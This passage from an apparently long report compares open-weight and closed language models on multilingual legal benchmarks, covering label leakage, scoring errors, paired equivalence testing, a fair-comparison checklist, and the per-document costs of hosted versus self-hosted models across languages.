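| Lithuanian, case type | 98.6% | 94.8% | 88.6% | 95.7% |
| Czech, document form | 93.1% | 95.5% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Polish, document form | 73.8% | 71.6% | 70.6% | 68.9% |

An open-weight model was ahead on French document forms and Lithuanian case types when the names were shown, but Sonnet 5 was ahead by 8.8 and 7.1 points, respectively, when they were masked. A court relying on the original scores would have concluded that open-weight models were slightly better at both tasks.

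Closed models can also rely on label names. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller closed model, fell from 100% to 66.9% on the Dutch test, while Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 100% to 99.5%. Some of Haiku's losses in other tests occurred because, without a label to copy, it more often replied with a whole paragraph, and the scoring program reads only the first line.

The closed models' lead after masking therefore comes from Sonnet 5 alone. Only Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 come from a leading closed family. The third closed model is Amazon's Nova Pro, and the study includes no GPT or Gemini model. Sonnet 5 is also one of the newest models tested, while five of the six open-weight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may partly reflect age.

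Even with masking, these tasks do not test legal understanding alone. Half of the Dutch documents are opinions from the office of the Procurator General, an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court, and the masked text still names that office. The models that did well after masking probably used this clue. On the Polish test, however, the models did more than copy, since they still scored between 57% and 71% after masking cut the scan's score from 66% to 33%.

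The labels can also be wrong or meaningless. The French registry puts some decisions in a leftover category called "autre" (other), although many of them are ordinary rulings of the Cour de cassation. Decisions labelled "autre" make up 21% of the test of French document forms, and no model got more than 2.4% of them right. Without them, accuracy ranged from 68.6% to 98.1%.

### A scoring error that hid correct Czech answers

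An earlier version of the same study contained a mistake that a test in English would probably never reveal. The scoring program listed Czech labels without accents, such as "usneseni" for a procedural resolution. It therefore marked five of the seven models then in the study wrong for using the correct spelling, "usnesení".

The error lowered scores on the Czech test by up to 90 percentage points. Ovcharov had reported accuracies between 0.3% and 74.8% for seven models, and the corrected range is 69.8% to 93.1%. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron Super 3 clearly led the original ranking. After the correction, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, but not significantly higher than Mistral Large 3.

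The mistake also made adding three solved examples to the prompt seem to raise the average Czech score by 35.8 points. With correct scoring, the examples lowered the average by 1.9 points. They had probably shown the models the unaccented spelling.

English tests have similar problems. When Singh rescored the same model output, changing only the program that picks out the final answer, the model's accuracy on a school mathematics test went from 23.2% to 56.6%.

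### Paired tests and a worked example

When two models answer the same questions, the fairest way to compare them is question by question. The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong, because these do not favour either model. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got a remaining question right.

Suppose two models, A and B, classify the same 500 court decisions. Both are right on 380 and both are wrong on 70. Only A is right on another 30, and only B is right on the remaining 20, so A's accuracy is 82% and B's is 80%.

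1. The gap is (30 − 20) / 500, or 2 percentage points.
2. The p-value is the chance that 50 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20. It is about 0.20, so the difference is not significant.
3. For each document, the difference between the models is 1, 0 or −1. The variance of this difference is 50/500 − 0.02², or 0.0996, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.0996/500), or 1.41 points.
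4. The 95% confidence interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 1.41, which runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points.
5. The equivalence test uses the 90% interval, 2 ± 1.645 × 1.41, which runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 points.

The data do not show that A is better or that the models are equal. Because the interval extends to 4.3 points, the models would fail an equivalence test with a preset margin of 3 points but pass one with a preset margin of 5.

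The paired method already uses the data well. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a 95% interval of about −2.9 to 6.9 points.

Singh gives a formula for the number of documents an equivalence test needs: n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)², where d is the share of documents on which exactly one model is right and m is the margin. It is meant to give the test an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the models are truly equal. With d = 0.10 and m = 0.03, it gives 687 documents, which is too few because the formula allows for a failure in only one of the two one-sided tests. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 allows for both and gives about 950. If one model were really one percentage point more accurate than the other, the test would need about 1,550 documents.

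Showing a difference can take even more data. A study would need about 1,950 documents like these for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, according to the formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026). Kotawala also checked the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with 12,032 questions. In four of the nine pairs of models ranked next to each other, the gap was too small to detect reliably, even with that many questions.

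### Real ties that do not show equality

Published ties often look like the worked example. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares GPT-5 with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on speeches from the German parliament and finds no significant difference in any setting. But all four comparisons with examples in the prompt favoured GPT-5, by 1.0 to 3.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the upper end of each 95% interval was at least 5.9 points. GPT-5 could therefore be about six points better, or slightly worse. The Hebrew test described earlier is much stronger evidence that the models it compared perform similarly, because its interval reached only 2.7 points.

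In Multi-Legal-Bench's test of French case outcomes, which has no label leakage, Sonnet 5 was right on 44.2% of the 810 cases and the open-weight Qwen3 235B on 41.0%. The difference is not significant, but the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 6.8 points, so the result would not show equality even if gaps of up to 5 points counted as equal. The models also often made mistakes on different cases. Sonnet alone was right on 173 cases and Qwen alone on 147, so on 40% of the cases one model was right and the other wrong.

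Singh found the same pattern when comparing original models with compressed versions, which many people use for self-hosting. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. A court that switches to a compressed model with the same score may still see different results on individual documents.

The number of models in a comparison matters too. In the twelve usable tests of Multi-Legal-Bench, 234 of the 432 possible pairs of models differed significantly. Yet one model beat all the others in only two tests, the French and Lithuanian ones, and both winners were open-weight. Sonnet 5 led those two tests after masking. The lack of a single best model is therefore compatible with large differences between most of the models.

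### Ceilings and averages

A test that is too easy produces a tie near 100%, known as a ceiling effect. *UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), a Ukrainian companion to the five-country study, tested models on sorting court decisions into civil, criminal, commercial and administrative cases. The seven larger models scored between 96.4% and 97.4%. The small open-weight Ministral 8B scored 97.5%, level with the far larger Mistral Large 3 at 97.4%. Ministral 8B did worse on harder tasks, scoring 40.6% at identifying the subject of a case, compared with 47.9% for Mistral Large 3.

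An average can also hide gaps that cancel out. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested how well models use software tools in English, and set an equivalence margin of 10 points before comparing the results. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B passed 60.0% of the runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. The 90% interval for the gap ran from −4.0 to 5.1 points, so the two were equivalent overall.

Gemma followed simple instructions without tools in 100% of runs, against 80% for GPT-5. On long tasks that require planning, GPT-5 passed 10% and Gemma none, so an organisation that needs planning would learn little from the overall tie. For three levels of difficulty in between, the 95% intervals were more than 30 points wide, so the study could not show whether the models were equal. Each of these levels had only five tasks, which the researchers ran in three wordings, three times each.

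### Questions that models have seen or can guess

Court decisions are public, so models may have read them in training. To check, Ovcharov compared accuracy on decisions from 2023 or earlier with accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine models did slightly worse on the newer ones, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, whose training data end before 2025, lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, which is typical of the group. This is some evidence that memorisation did not affect the ranking, but it cannot rule out an effect.

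Multiple-choice exams have a different weakness, which can make a gap look larger than it is. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from exams for Ukrainian judges and showed models the options without the question. To remove questions with obvious answers, Ovcharov dropped those that Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way, which left 8,128. Random guessing would get 25% of these right, but some models did much better:

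| Model | Type | Right without seeing the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | closed | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 27.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open-weight | 26.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | open-weight | 25.3% |

The strongest closed models can apparently recognise which option is worded like real law. In one question about what a child under 14 may do alone, the right answer has the word "minor" before "everyday transactions", while a wrong one has "various", which is not legal language. Spotting this takes some knowledge of Ukrainian law, so the closed models' advantage is real, but it does not show that they are better at applying the law to a question, which is what the exam is supposed to test.

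Ovcharov found little sign that the models had memorised the exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro could reproduce a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at guessing the answers to those questions. Filtering with one model did not protect the test against stronger ones. The options in LEXam only point to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", so its questions do not have this problem and the closed models' lead there must have another cause.

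Translated tests can hide a gap between models, because a text that keeps the structure of the English original may be easier than a native one for a model that is weak in the language. They can also create a gap, as may have happened in the game test. Including some native texts addresses both problems, even if there are only enough to check the main result.

### Prompts, reasoning settings and model choice

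A prompt refined on one model, as in the radiology study, may not suit another. Adding solved examples to the prompt can also change a ranking. In a test on the form of Ukrainian court decisions, Qwen3 32B scored 76.1% and Llama 3.3 70B 74.1% without examples. With three examples, Qwen scored 76.5% and Llama 91.8%. Both models are open-weight, but a comparison between an open and a closed model could change just as much.

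The wording of a prompt does not always matter much. Ovcharov asked the Ukrainian exam questions in five ways, and the accuracy of the three models tested varied by no more than 3.7 points. A researcher cannot know in advance whether the wording will matter, so several prompts are worth trying on each model.

Reasoning settings can make a larger difference. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemma 4 31B on a computer-security test. It scored 0.39 with reasoning off, which is the default, and 0.52 with reasoning on. Comparing Gemma at its default setting with a closed model that always reasons would therefore exaggerate the gap between them.

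Limits on run length have a similar effect. The security test normally stops a model after 70 messages and gives it zero for the task, even if it has already completed some of the steps. The open-weight DeepSeek-v4-flash hit this limit in 12 of 50 tasks. Its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when Garg and colleagues raised the limit.

The choice of models can determine the result, as when Gemini was compared with a 3-billion-parameter Llama on XNLI. Comparing an open-weight model from 2025 with a closed model from 2024, as in the privacy-policy study, also gives the open-weight model a better chance.

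### Changing the metric: CTI-REALM

Some rankings depend on how answers are scored. In the Ukrainian study, Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy at predicting case outcomes, 62.3%. But 61% of the claims in the test succeeded, and Nemotron predicted success for nearly every claim. Its macro-F1 was 0.227, the lowest of the seven larger models, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.406.

Garg and colleagues report a case where the metric changes the comparison between open and closed models. Their October 2026 study uses CTI-REALM, an English test in which a model reads a report about a computer attack, searches a company's logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. They ran 19 open-weight and 7 closed models. The task has five stages, and the researchers scored four of them with both the test's original metrics and their own. They applied the new metrics to the stored runs, so the models'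 work was the same under both.

In one stage, the model has to identify the techniques the attackers used. The original metric searches everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, for the official codes of the right techniques. Wrong codes do not lower the score, and a model that describes a technique correctly without its code gets no credit, although the model is never told to give codes. The new metric scores only the techniques that the model lists in its final rule.

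In another stage, the model searches the logs. The original metric gives credit if at least two different searches found something. The new one checks whether the model tested the search it finally submitted. GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model, passed the original check on 52% of the tasks and the new one on all of them. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra passed the original check on 78% and the new one on 48%.

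The new metrics reversed the open-weight models' lead in both stages. The table shows the median score of each group:

| Stage | Metric | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying techniques | original | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Identifying techniques | new | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Searching the logs | original | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Searching the logs | new | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Bias in the model judges is an unlikely cause. Three open-weight models judged the techniques and were also among the models tested, so any bias towards similar models would have helped the open-weight group. The second stage used no model judges.

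The reversal concerns the median model in each group. The best open-weight and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other on each new metric. The medians also depend on which models each group includes. Three of the seven closed models were versions of GPT-5.6, which the original metrics had penalised heavily. The choice of metrics matters little to a buyer who wants only the strongest model, but it changes the conclusion for one who wants to know how open-weight models generally compare.

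### A checklist for a fair comparison

Singh recommends that any comparison of similar models include a margin, an equivalence test, the number of answers that changed, the required sample size and the individual answers. The other items below follow from the problems described in this section.

1. **Choose current models of similar standing.** Include the strongest closed and open-weight models available, and smaller ones if the user's hardware requires them. Record the exact version and any compression. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises reviewers to expect information about stable versions in the methods section.
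2. **Set the equivalence margin first.** Base it on what a wrong answer costs the user, and calculate how many documents the test needs.
3. **Use native, recent documents.** Prefer texts published after the models' training data end. If the test has to use translations, ask native speakers to check them.
4. **Look for leaked answers.** Report the score for always giving the most common label and the score of a keyword scan. Then mask the label names and test several models again. For multiple-choice questions, hide the question and see how many answers the models still get right.
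5. **Give every model the same chance.** Spend equal effort on each model's prompt, and do this on documents outside the test. Report results with and without reasoning where possible, and count how many answers hit a length limit.
6. **Read the answers marked wrong.** Do this for every model and language, to catch errors in spelling, format or labels.
7. **Choose a metric that matches the job.** Add a second one, and say so if the ranking changes. If a model judge does the grading, compare its grades with those of experts in each language.
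8. **Compare the models document by document.** Report the gap, its confidence interval and the number of documents on which only one model was right.
9. **Show results for each language and task.** An overall average can hide a serious weakness in the one language a court needs.
10. **Publish the individual answers.** None of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited came with the answers needed to check it.

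## What the models cost to run

If an open-weight and a closed model perform a task about equally well, the choice between them may depend on cost. Providers quote prices per million tokens, but a court or hospital needs to know the cost per document. A model with a lower token price can cost more per document, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and some generate thousands of extra tokens before they answer.

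### The cost formula

When a service charges by the token, the cost of processing a set of documents is

cost = N × (W × f × p_in + T × p_out)

N is the number of documents and W the number of words in each. The token fertility, f, is the average number of tokens the model splits a word into. T is the number of tokens the model writes for each document, and p_in and p_out are the prices of one input token and one output token.

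Providers charge for a reasoning model's written steps as output even if the user never sees them, so the number of billed tokens is easy to underestimate. A model that writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before a 200-token answer produces 11 times as much output as the answer alone. Output also costs more per token than input. Hakimov and colleagues list output prices two to six times the input prices for the nine models in the 30-language game test.

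Self-hosting has no token price, but the user pays for rented or purchased hardware, electricity, and staff to keep the system running. These costs hardly change with the number of documents until the server reaches capacity, so the cost per document falls as volume grows.

### Why some languages need more tokens

A tokenizer is the part of a model that splits text into tokens. To build one, developers usually start with small pieces of text, such as single characters, and repeatedly join the pair that occurs most often in a large sample. They stop when the list of tokens reaches a set size. Common English words end up as single tokens because the samples contain so much English, while words in smaller languages stay in pieces.

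Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured the effect on the same sentences in 25 languages, using six tokenizers:

| Language | Average tokens per word | Lowest and highest tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21–1.25 |
| French | 1.52 | 1.40–1.67 |
| German | 1.76 | 1.55–1.98 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88–2.60 |
| Irish | 2.28 | 1.93–2.47 |
| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16–3.62 |
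| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61–3.41 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29–5.73 |
| Maltese | 3.10 | 2.61–3.39 |

The tokenizers produce similar token counts for English but very different ones for Greek and Ukrainian. The Ukrainian word for "responsibility", *vidpovidalnist* in Latin letters, becomes four tokens in Google's Gemma 2 and nine in Alibaba's Qwen3. A tokenizer with a longer list of tokens does not necessarily split words into fewer of them. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 both have about 128,000 tokens, but Llama splits this word into four and DeepSeek into eight. Ovcharov suggests that Qwen and DeepSeek give fewer of their tokens to Cyrillic text because their developers trained them mainly on English and Chinese.

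In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) tested how the sample text affects token counts by building several tokenizers of the same size from equal amounts of European Parliament debates, changing only the share of French. With no French in the sample, a French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English version. With 25% French, it needed 1.17 times as many. Raising the share to 75% reduced the French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the English ones by 3.8%. A modest amount of text in a language may therefore remove most of its disadvantage, although a commercial tokenizer has to divide its list of tokens among many languages and computer code.

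Languages need different numbers of words to express the same thing, so tokens per word is an imperfect measure of cost. Finnish often uses one word where English uses three. Comparing the token counts of a text and its translation is therefore safer. Serval did this with professionally translated news, using seven tokenizers from current models. French needed between 31% and 58% more tokens than English. Hindi needed 34% more with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, but more than four times as many as English with Qwen3's.

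*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) gives a formula for the extra cost of reading a text in another language instead of English. It multiplies the input price by the number of tokens in the English text and by the ratio of the other language's token count to the English count, minus one. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, this ratio is 1.36 for French. At GPT-4o's input price of $2.50 per million tokens, 1,000 documents of 5,600 English tokens each would cost $14.00 to read in English and about $5 more in French.

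A tokenizer can also make a model more expensive in every language. Serval counted about 84,000 tokens in the English news texts with the tokenizer of Anthropic's newest Claude models, and 52,000 to 54,000 with the other six tokenizers. At the same price per token, these Claude models would cost about 60% more to read the same English text.

In long tasks, a language that needs more tokens can also reach a higher price tier sooner. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for requests of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated an assistant that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at each step and resends the whole history. The French version crossed the threshold at step 29 and the English one at step 41. Between those steps, each French request cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. The simulation ignores the discounts that providers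 often give for recently processed text.

### Token price usually matters more than fertility

Qwen3 splits Ukrainian court decisions into 60% more tokens than Llama 4 Maverick does, and about 47% more than Llama 3.3. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, measured this on 100 decisions from the national registry. A 1,000-word decision has about 2,430 tokens in Maverick and 3,900 in Qwen3. Qwen3's input price per token would have to be 38% lower than Maverick's for the same text to cost the same as input.

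Token prices often vary between models by much more than this. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares list prices from November 2026 and finds that processing English text costs 16 times as much with GPT-4o as with Sarvam 105B, an open-weight Indian model. The researchers conclude that the extra tokens for Indian languages matter most when comparing languages on the same model.

*The African Language Tax* (2026) separates the effects of tokenizer and price for languages in the Ethiopic script, such as Amharic. Moving from GPT-4o to Google's open-weight Gemma 4 reduces the input cost about 19-fold, because Gemma 4's tokenizer produces about a third as many tokens per word and GPT-4o's input price per token is 6.4 times as high. These languages are an extreme case, because GPT-4o's tokenizer handles their script badly.

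A larger model is not always worth its higher price. In the Ukrainian study, which tested both of these open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 (120 billion parameters) had a higher combined score on three legal tasks than Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) and cost a third as much to run. The two models use almost the same number of tokens per word, 3.08 and 3.06, so the saving does not come from the tokenizer.

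The quality comparison may favour Nemotron, because Ovcharov labelled the case outcomes with a keyword program and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used Nemotron to settle disagreements. Nemotron helped decide 68 of the 273 labels, and its lead over Mistral on this task, 96.0% to 91.6%, amounts to only about 12 documents. However, Nemotron also led by 98.9% to 95.6% at identifying the type of case, where the labels came from the court registry. Mistral, the larger model, was at least no better on these tasks.

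### The bill in 30 languages

Hakimov and colleagues recorded the tokens that each model used in their games and multiplied them by list prices. Across all models, the median non-English language cost 31% more than English and had a 10% lower score. The table shows the cost in dollars of one full run of the games:

| Model | Type | English | Finnish | Maltese | Lithuanian | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
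| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 30.60 | 41.40 | 44.20 | 85.30 | 82.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 24.70 | 30.20 | 33.10 | 53.60 | 53.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 5.22 | 8.43 | 11.80 | 14.20 | 17.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open-weight | 2.67 | 3.93 | 5.03 | 3.59 | 5.10 |
| Gemma 4 26B | open-weight | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Hakimov and colleagues write that speakers of Finnish, Maltese or Estonian spend about twice as much as English speakers on the same task. They base this on tokens per word, but the cost differences they report are smaller for most models. GPT-5.4, for example, cost 22% more in Finnish than in English and 34% more in Maltese.

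Irish is the most expensive language. The median model cost 2.2 times as much to run in Irish as in English and kept 58% of its English score. The number of tokens per word cannot be the main cause, because it is lower in Irish than in Maltese. GPT-5.4 also cost far more to run in Lithuanian ($53.60) than in the closely related Latvian ($32.10), although the two languages have similar numbers of tokens per word. The researchers do not explain these differences. Some games may have lasted longer in Irish and Lithuanian.

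The open-weight models were still cheaper in Irish, but GLM-5.2's price advantage was smaller than in English. GPT-5.4 cost 4.7 times as much as GLM-5.2 in English and 3.1 times as much in Irish.

Low costs in this test can be misleading, because a game ends early when the model breaks the rules, so it uses fewer tokens. Relative to English, Gemma seemed to give the best value in Portuguese and Spanish, where a run cost only $0.30. These are the two languages where the sorting game appears faulty, so part of the saving probably comes from games that stopped early.

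### Ten thousand documents

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o scored almost the same on the privacy-policy study's task. Moran and colleagues paid about $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens for GPT-OSS-120B through a cloud provider, while GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10. The two models use the same basic tokenizer, so they use the same number of tokens per word.

Suppose that a regulator wants to check 10,000 documents of 4,000 words each, and that the model writes 200 tokens per document. Hakimov and colleagues found about 1.4 tokens per word in English and between 2.6 and 3.1 in languages such as Estonian, Hungarian and Maltese. At 1.4 tokens per word:

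1. The input is 10,000 × 4,000 × 1.4, or 56 million tokens.
2. The output is 10,000 × 200, or 2 million tokens.
3. GPT-OSS-120B costs 56 × $0.05 + 2 × $0.27, or about $3.
4. GPT-4o costs 56 × $2.50 + 2 × $10, or $160.

At 2.8 tokens per word, the input doubles and the total cost is about $6 for the open-weight model and $300 for the closed one. The open-weight model is almost 50 times cheaper in both cases.

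This gap is unusually large because one model is a cheap open-weight model and the other is a closed model from 2024 that still cost $2.50 per million input tokens in May 2026. The next table repeats the calculation with newer models. The GPT-6.1 price is from November 2026 and the others are from July 2026. The last column assumes the model also writes 2,000 reasoning tokens per document. The Claude figures include 50% more tokens throughout, because Claude used roughly that many more than the median model in the 30-language study.

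| Model | Type | Price per million tokens, in / out | 1.4 tokens per word | 2.8 tokens per word | 1.4 tokens per word, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | open-weight | $0.07 / $0.35 | $5 | $9 | $12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open-weight | $0.44 / $0.87 | $26 | $51 | $44 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open-weight | $0.50 / $2.20 | $32 | $60 | $76 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | $1.00 / $4.00 | $64 | $120 | $144 |
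| GPT-6.1 | closed | $2.00 / $10.00 | $132 | $244 | $332 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | $2.50 / $15.00 | $170 | $310 | $470 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5.00 / $25.00 | $495 | $915 | $1,245 |

GPT-6.1 costs about twice as much as GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the game test, and about 29 times as much as Gemma 4 26B. The saving from an open-weight model therefore depends on how good a model the task needs. Reasoning more than doubles the cost of every model here except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose output is unusually cheap.

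For a batch of 10,000 documents, even $332 may be less than the cost of a few hours of a lawyer's time. The price difference between models matters more for very large collections, such as Ukraine's court registry, which holds over 120 million decisions. If the decisions average 1,000 words each and 2.8 tokens per word, reading them all once would cost about $670,000 with GPT-6.1 and $24,000 with Gemma 4 26B, excluding the cost of output.

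### Renting a server

Suppose a server that can run GPT-OSS-120B rents for $3 an hour, though actual rates vary. A month has about 730 hours, so running the server all the time costs about $2,190 a month.

At 1.4 tokens per word, the documents in the example cost 1.6 cents each with GPT-4o. The server costs $2,190 a month, so it breaks even at about 137,000 documents a month. Against GPT-6.1, which costs 1.3 cents per document, it breaks even at about 166,000. Staff time spent on the server raises both figures. If that time costs $2,000 a month, the break-even point against GPT-4o rises to about 262,000 documents.

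The hosted version of GPT-OSS-120B costs a thirtieth of a cent per document. The server would have to process about 6.6 million documents a month to cost less per document.

One server probably could not process 6.6 million documents a month, which would require writing about 500 tokens and reading about 14,000 every second. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, give a speed of 220 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B on two Nvidia A100 graphics processors. Even if reading took no time, this server could finish only about 2.9 million documents a month, which the hosted model would process for less than $1,000.

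The lower target of 137,000 documents is more realistic. It requires the server to read about 290 tokens per second and write about 10. A real server could probably manage this, because servers read text much faster than they write it and can work on many documents at once. If the 220 tokens per second covered both reading and writing, as Pan and colleagues assume in their cost formula, the limit would be about 100,000 documents and the server would not quite break even with GPT-4o. An organisation should therefore measure the speed on its own documents before it signs a contract.

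An organisation with less work can rent the server just for the hours it needs. At $3 an hour, the batch of 10,000 documents would cost about $220 at the slow estimate, or about $8 if reading took almost no time. The hosted model costs $3 for the same batch. Cost is therefore a weak reason to rent a server for this model when a hosted version is available. The stronger reason is to keep confidential documents away from outside model providers.

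### Buying the hardware

Pan and colleagues calculated how many months of use it takes to recover the price of the graphics processors. They divided that price by the monthly saving, which is what a closed service would charge for the same number of tokens minus the cost of electricity. The table shows five of their nine open-weight models. The fourth column gives each model's average difference from GPT-5 on English tests of science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

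| Open-weight model | Graphics processors | Price | Average score against GPT-5 | Months to break even with GPT-5 | Months to break even with Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | one RTX 5090 | $2,000 | −2.7 points | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | one A100 | $15,000 | −27.9 | 17.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | two A100s | $30,000 | −5.5 | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | four A100s | $60,000 | +0.5 | 34.0 | 4.3 |
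| Kimi K2 | sixteen A100s | $240,000 | −6.8 | 69.3 | 8.7 |

The time GPT-OSS-120B would take to pay for itself varies about eightfold depending on which closed service it is compared with. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude 4 Opus, but Opus 4.8 costs a third of that. GPT-OSS-120B would pay for itself in four months compared with Claude 4 Opus, and in about a year compared with Opus 4.8. Compared with GPT-6.1 it would take about 30 months, nearly the same as with GPT-5.

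Several assumptions make buying look better than it usually is. The calculation leaves out the cost of staff, as the researchers acknowledge, and of every part of the server except the graphics processors. It also assumes that the processors are busy for a full working day all month. An office that used them for only half that time would take about twice as long to break even.

The formula also assumes two output tokens for every input token. Legal and medical tasks often involve long documents and short answers, and closed services charge much less for input. In the example above, the model reads 28 tokens for each one it writes. At that ratio, with the same total number of tokens, GPT-OSS-120B would take about 13 years to pay for itself against GPT-5. The actual time would be shorter, because a server can read more tokens per second than it can write.

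Pan and colleagues did not compare buying a machine with using a hosted open model. At the prices Moran and colleagues paid, a host would charge about $27 for the two-processor machine's monthly output. The machine's electricity costs about $20 a month, so owning it would save about $7 a month, too little to recover the $30,000 purchase price.

Small models change this comparison because a $2,000 processor can run a model with about 30 billion parameters. A clinic that needs such a model for confidential records risks little money by buying the processor. The clinic still has to test the model in the language it works in, because Pan and colleagues' scores come from English tests.

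### A measured comparison

List prices do not show how many tokens each model will write. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, November 2026) recorded the actual usage of several models as they judged other models' answers. It covers 43,484 judgments on four sets of texts, with up to 47 language varieties in a set.

The total cost was $20.96 for the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B and $97.45 for GPT-6.1, including GPT-6.1's hidden reasoning. The researchers ran Qwen on their own hardware and estimated its cost from Alibaba's prices. They turned Qwen's reasoning off and set GPT-6.1's to low, so the 4.6-fold difference applies only to these settings.

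| Task | Languages | Qwen's accuracy | GPT-6.1's accuracy | Qwen's cost per 1,000 | GPT-6.1's cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence supported by the source passages? | 5 | 74.1% | 73.5% | $1.24 | $5.01 |
| Is this answer to an exam question right? | 23 | 82.9% | 96.1% | $0.16 | $0.82 |

The two models were about equally accurate at checking a sentence against source passages. Qwen scored slightly higher at choosing the better of two responses, with 74.7% against 72.0%. It was 13 points behind on the exam questions, where the judge had to know the answer. The gap was 8 points in German and 24 in Yoruba.

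On the exam questions, Qwen cost $0.66 less than GPT-6.1 per 1,000 judgments but made about 132 more mistakes. Using GPT-6.1 instead would therefore cost about half a cent for each mistake avoided. Few courts or hospitals would accept those mistakes for that saving, unless privacy rules prevented them from using a closed model.

A user can also send only the difficult cases to an expensive model. Liu and colleagues tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that gives probabilities for each possible verdict instead of writing text. Jev cost $2.64 for all 43,484 judgments and was right on 89.6% of the exam questions. When GPT-6.1 handled the 10% of cases where Jev was least confident, accuracy rose to 92.7%. By their figures, this combination would cost about $0.11 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $0.82 for using GPT-6.1 on everything. On the other tasks, the gain was less than one point.

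The language of the instructions also affects the cost. Translating Jev's instructions from English into the language of the text increased the input tokens by 14% to 39% and did not clearly improve the judgments.

### The price-performance frontier

A model is on the price-performance frontier if no other model is at least as accurate for the same price or less. A buyer who cares only about cost and accuracy need consider only these models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the frontier as of November 2025 for GPQA Diamond, an English test of graduate-level science questions. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on the whole test by the lowest available price per token.

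Open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle parts of the frontier, while closed models made up most of the low-error end. This fits the judging results, in which Qwen was good enough for some tasks and GPT-6.1 was clearly better on the one that needed the most knowledge.

Token prices alone can understate the cost of running reasoning models, which may have low prices but generate far more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because the newest models used so many more tokens that they cost more to run even though each token was cheaper.

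Providers rarely cut the price of an existing closed model, so users get most of the savings by switching to a newer one. A laboratory that keeps an old closed model to make its results repeatable therefore misses much of these savings. With an open-weight model, it can keep the same weights and move to a cheaper host.

In the 30-language study, four of the nine models are on a rough frontier of average score against average cost per language: Gemma 4 26B at $0.60, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $3.68, GLM-5.2 at $8.51 and GPT-5.4 at $32.70. Claude Opus 4.8 is not on it because it cost more than GPT-5.4 and scored lower. As in the science test, the highest-scoring model on the frontier is closed and the cheaper ones are open-weight.

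The trade-off between cost and score differs by language. In Irish, GLM-5.2 cost more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and scored less than 3 points higher. GPT-5.4 cost three times as much as GLM-5.2 and scored more than twice as high as either model.

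## Use, time lag and dependence on closed providers

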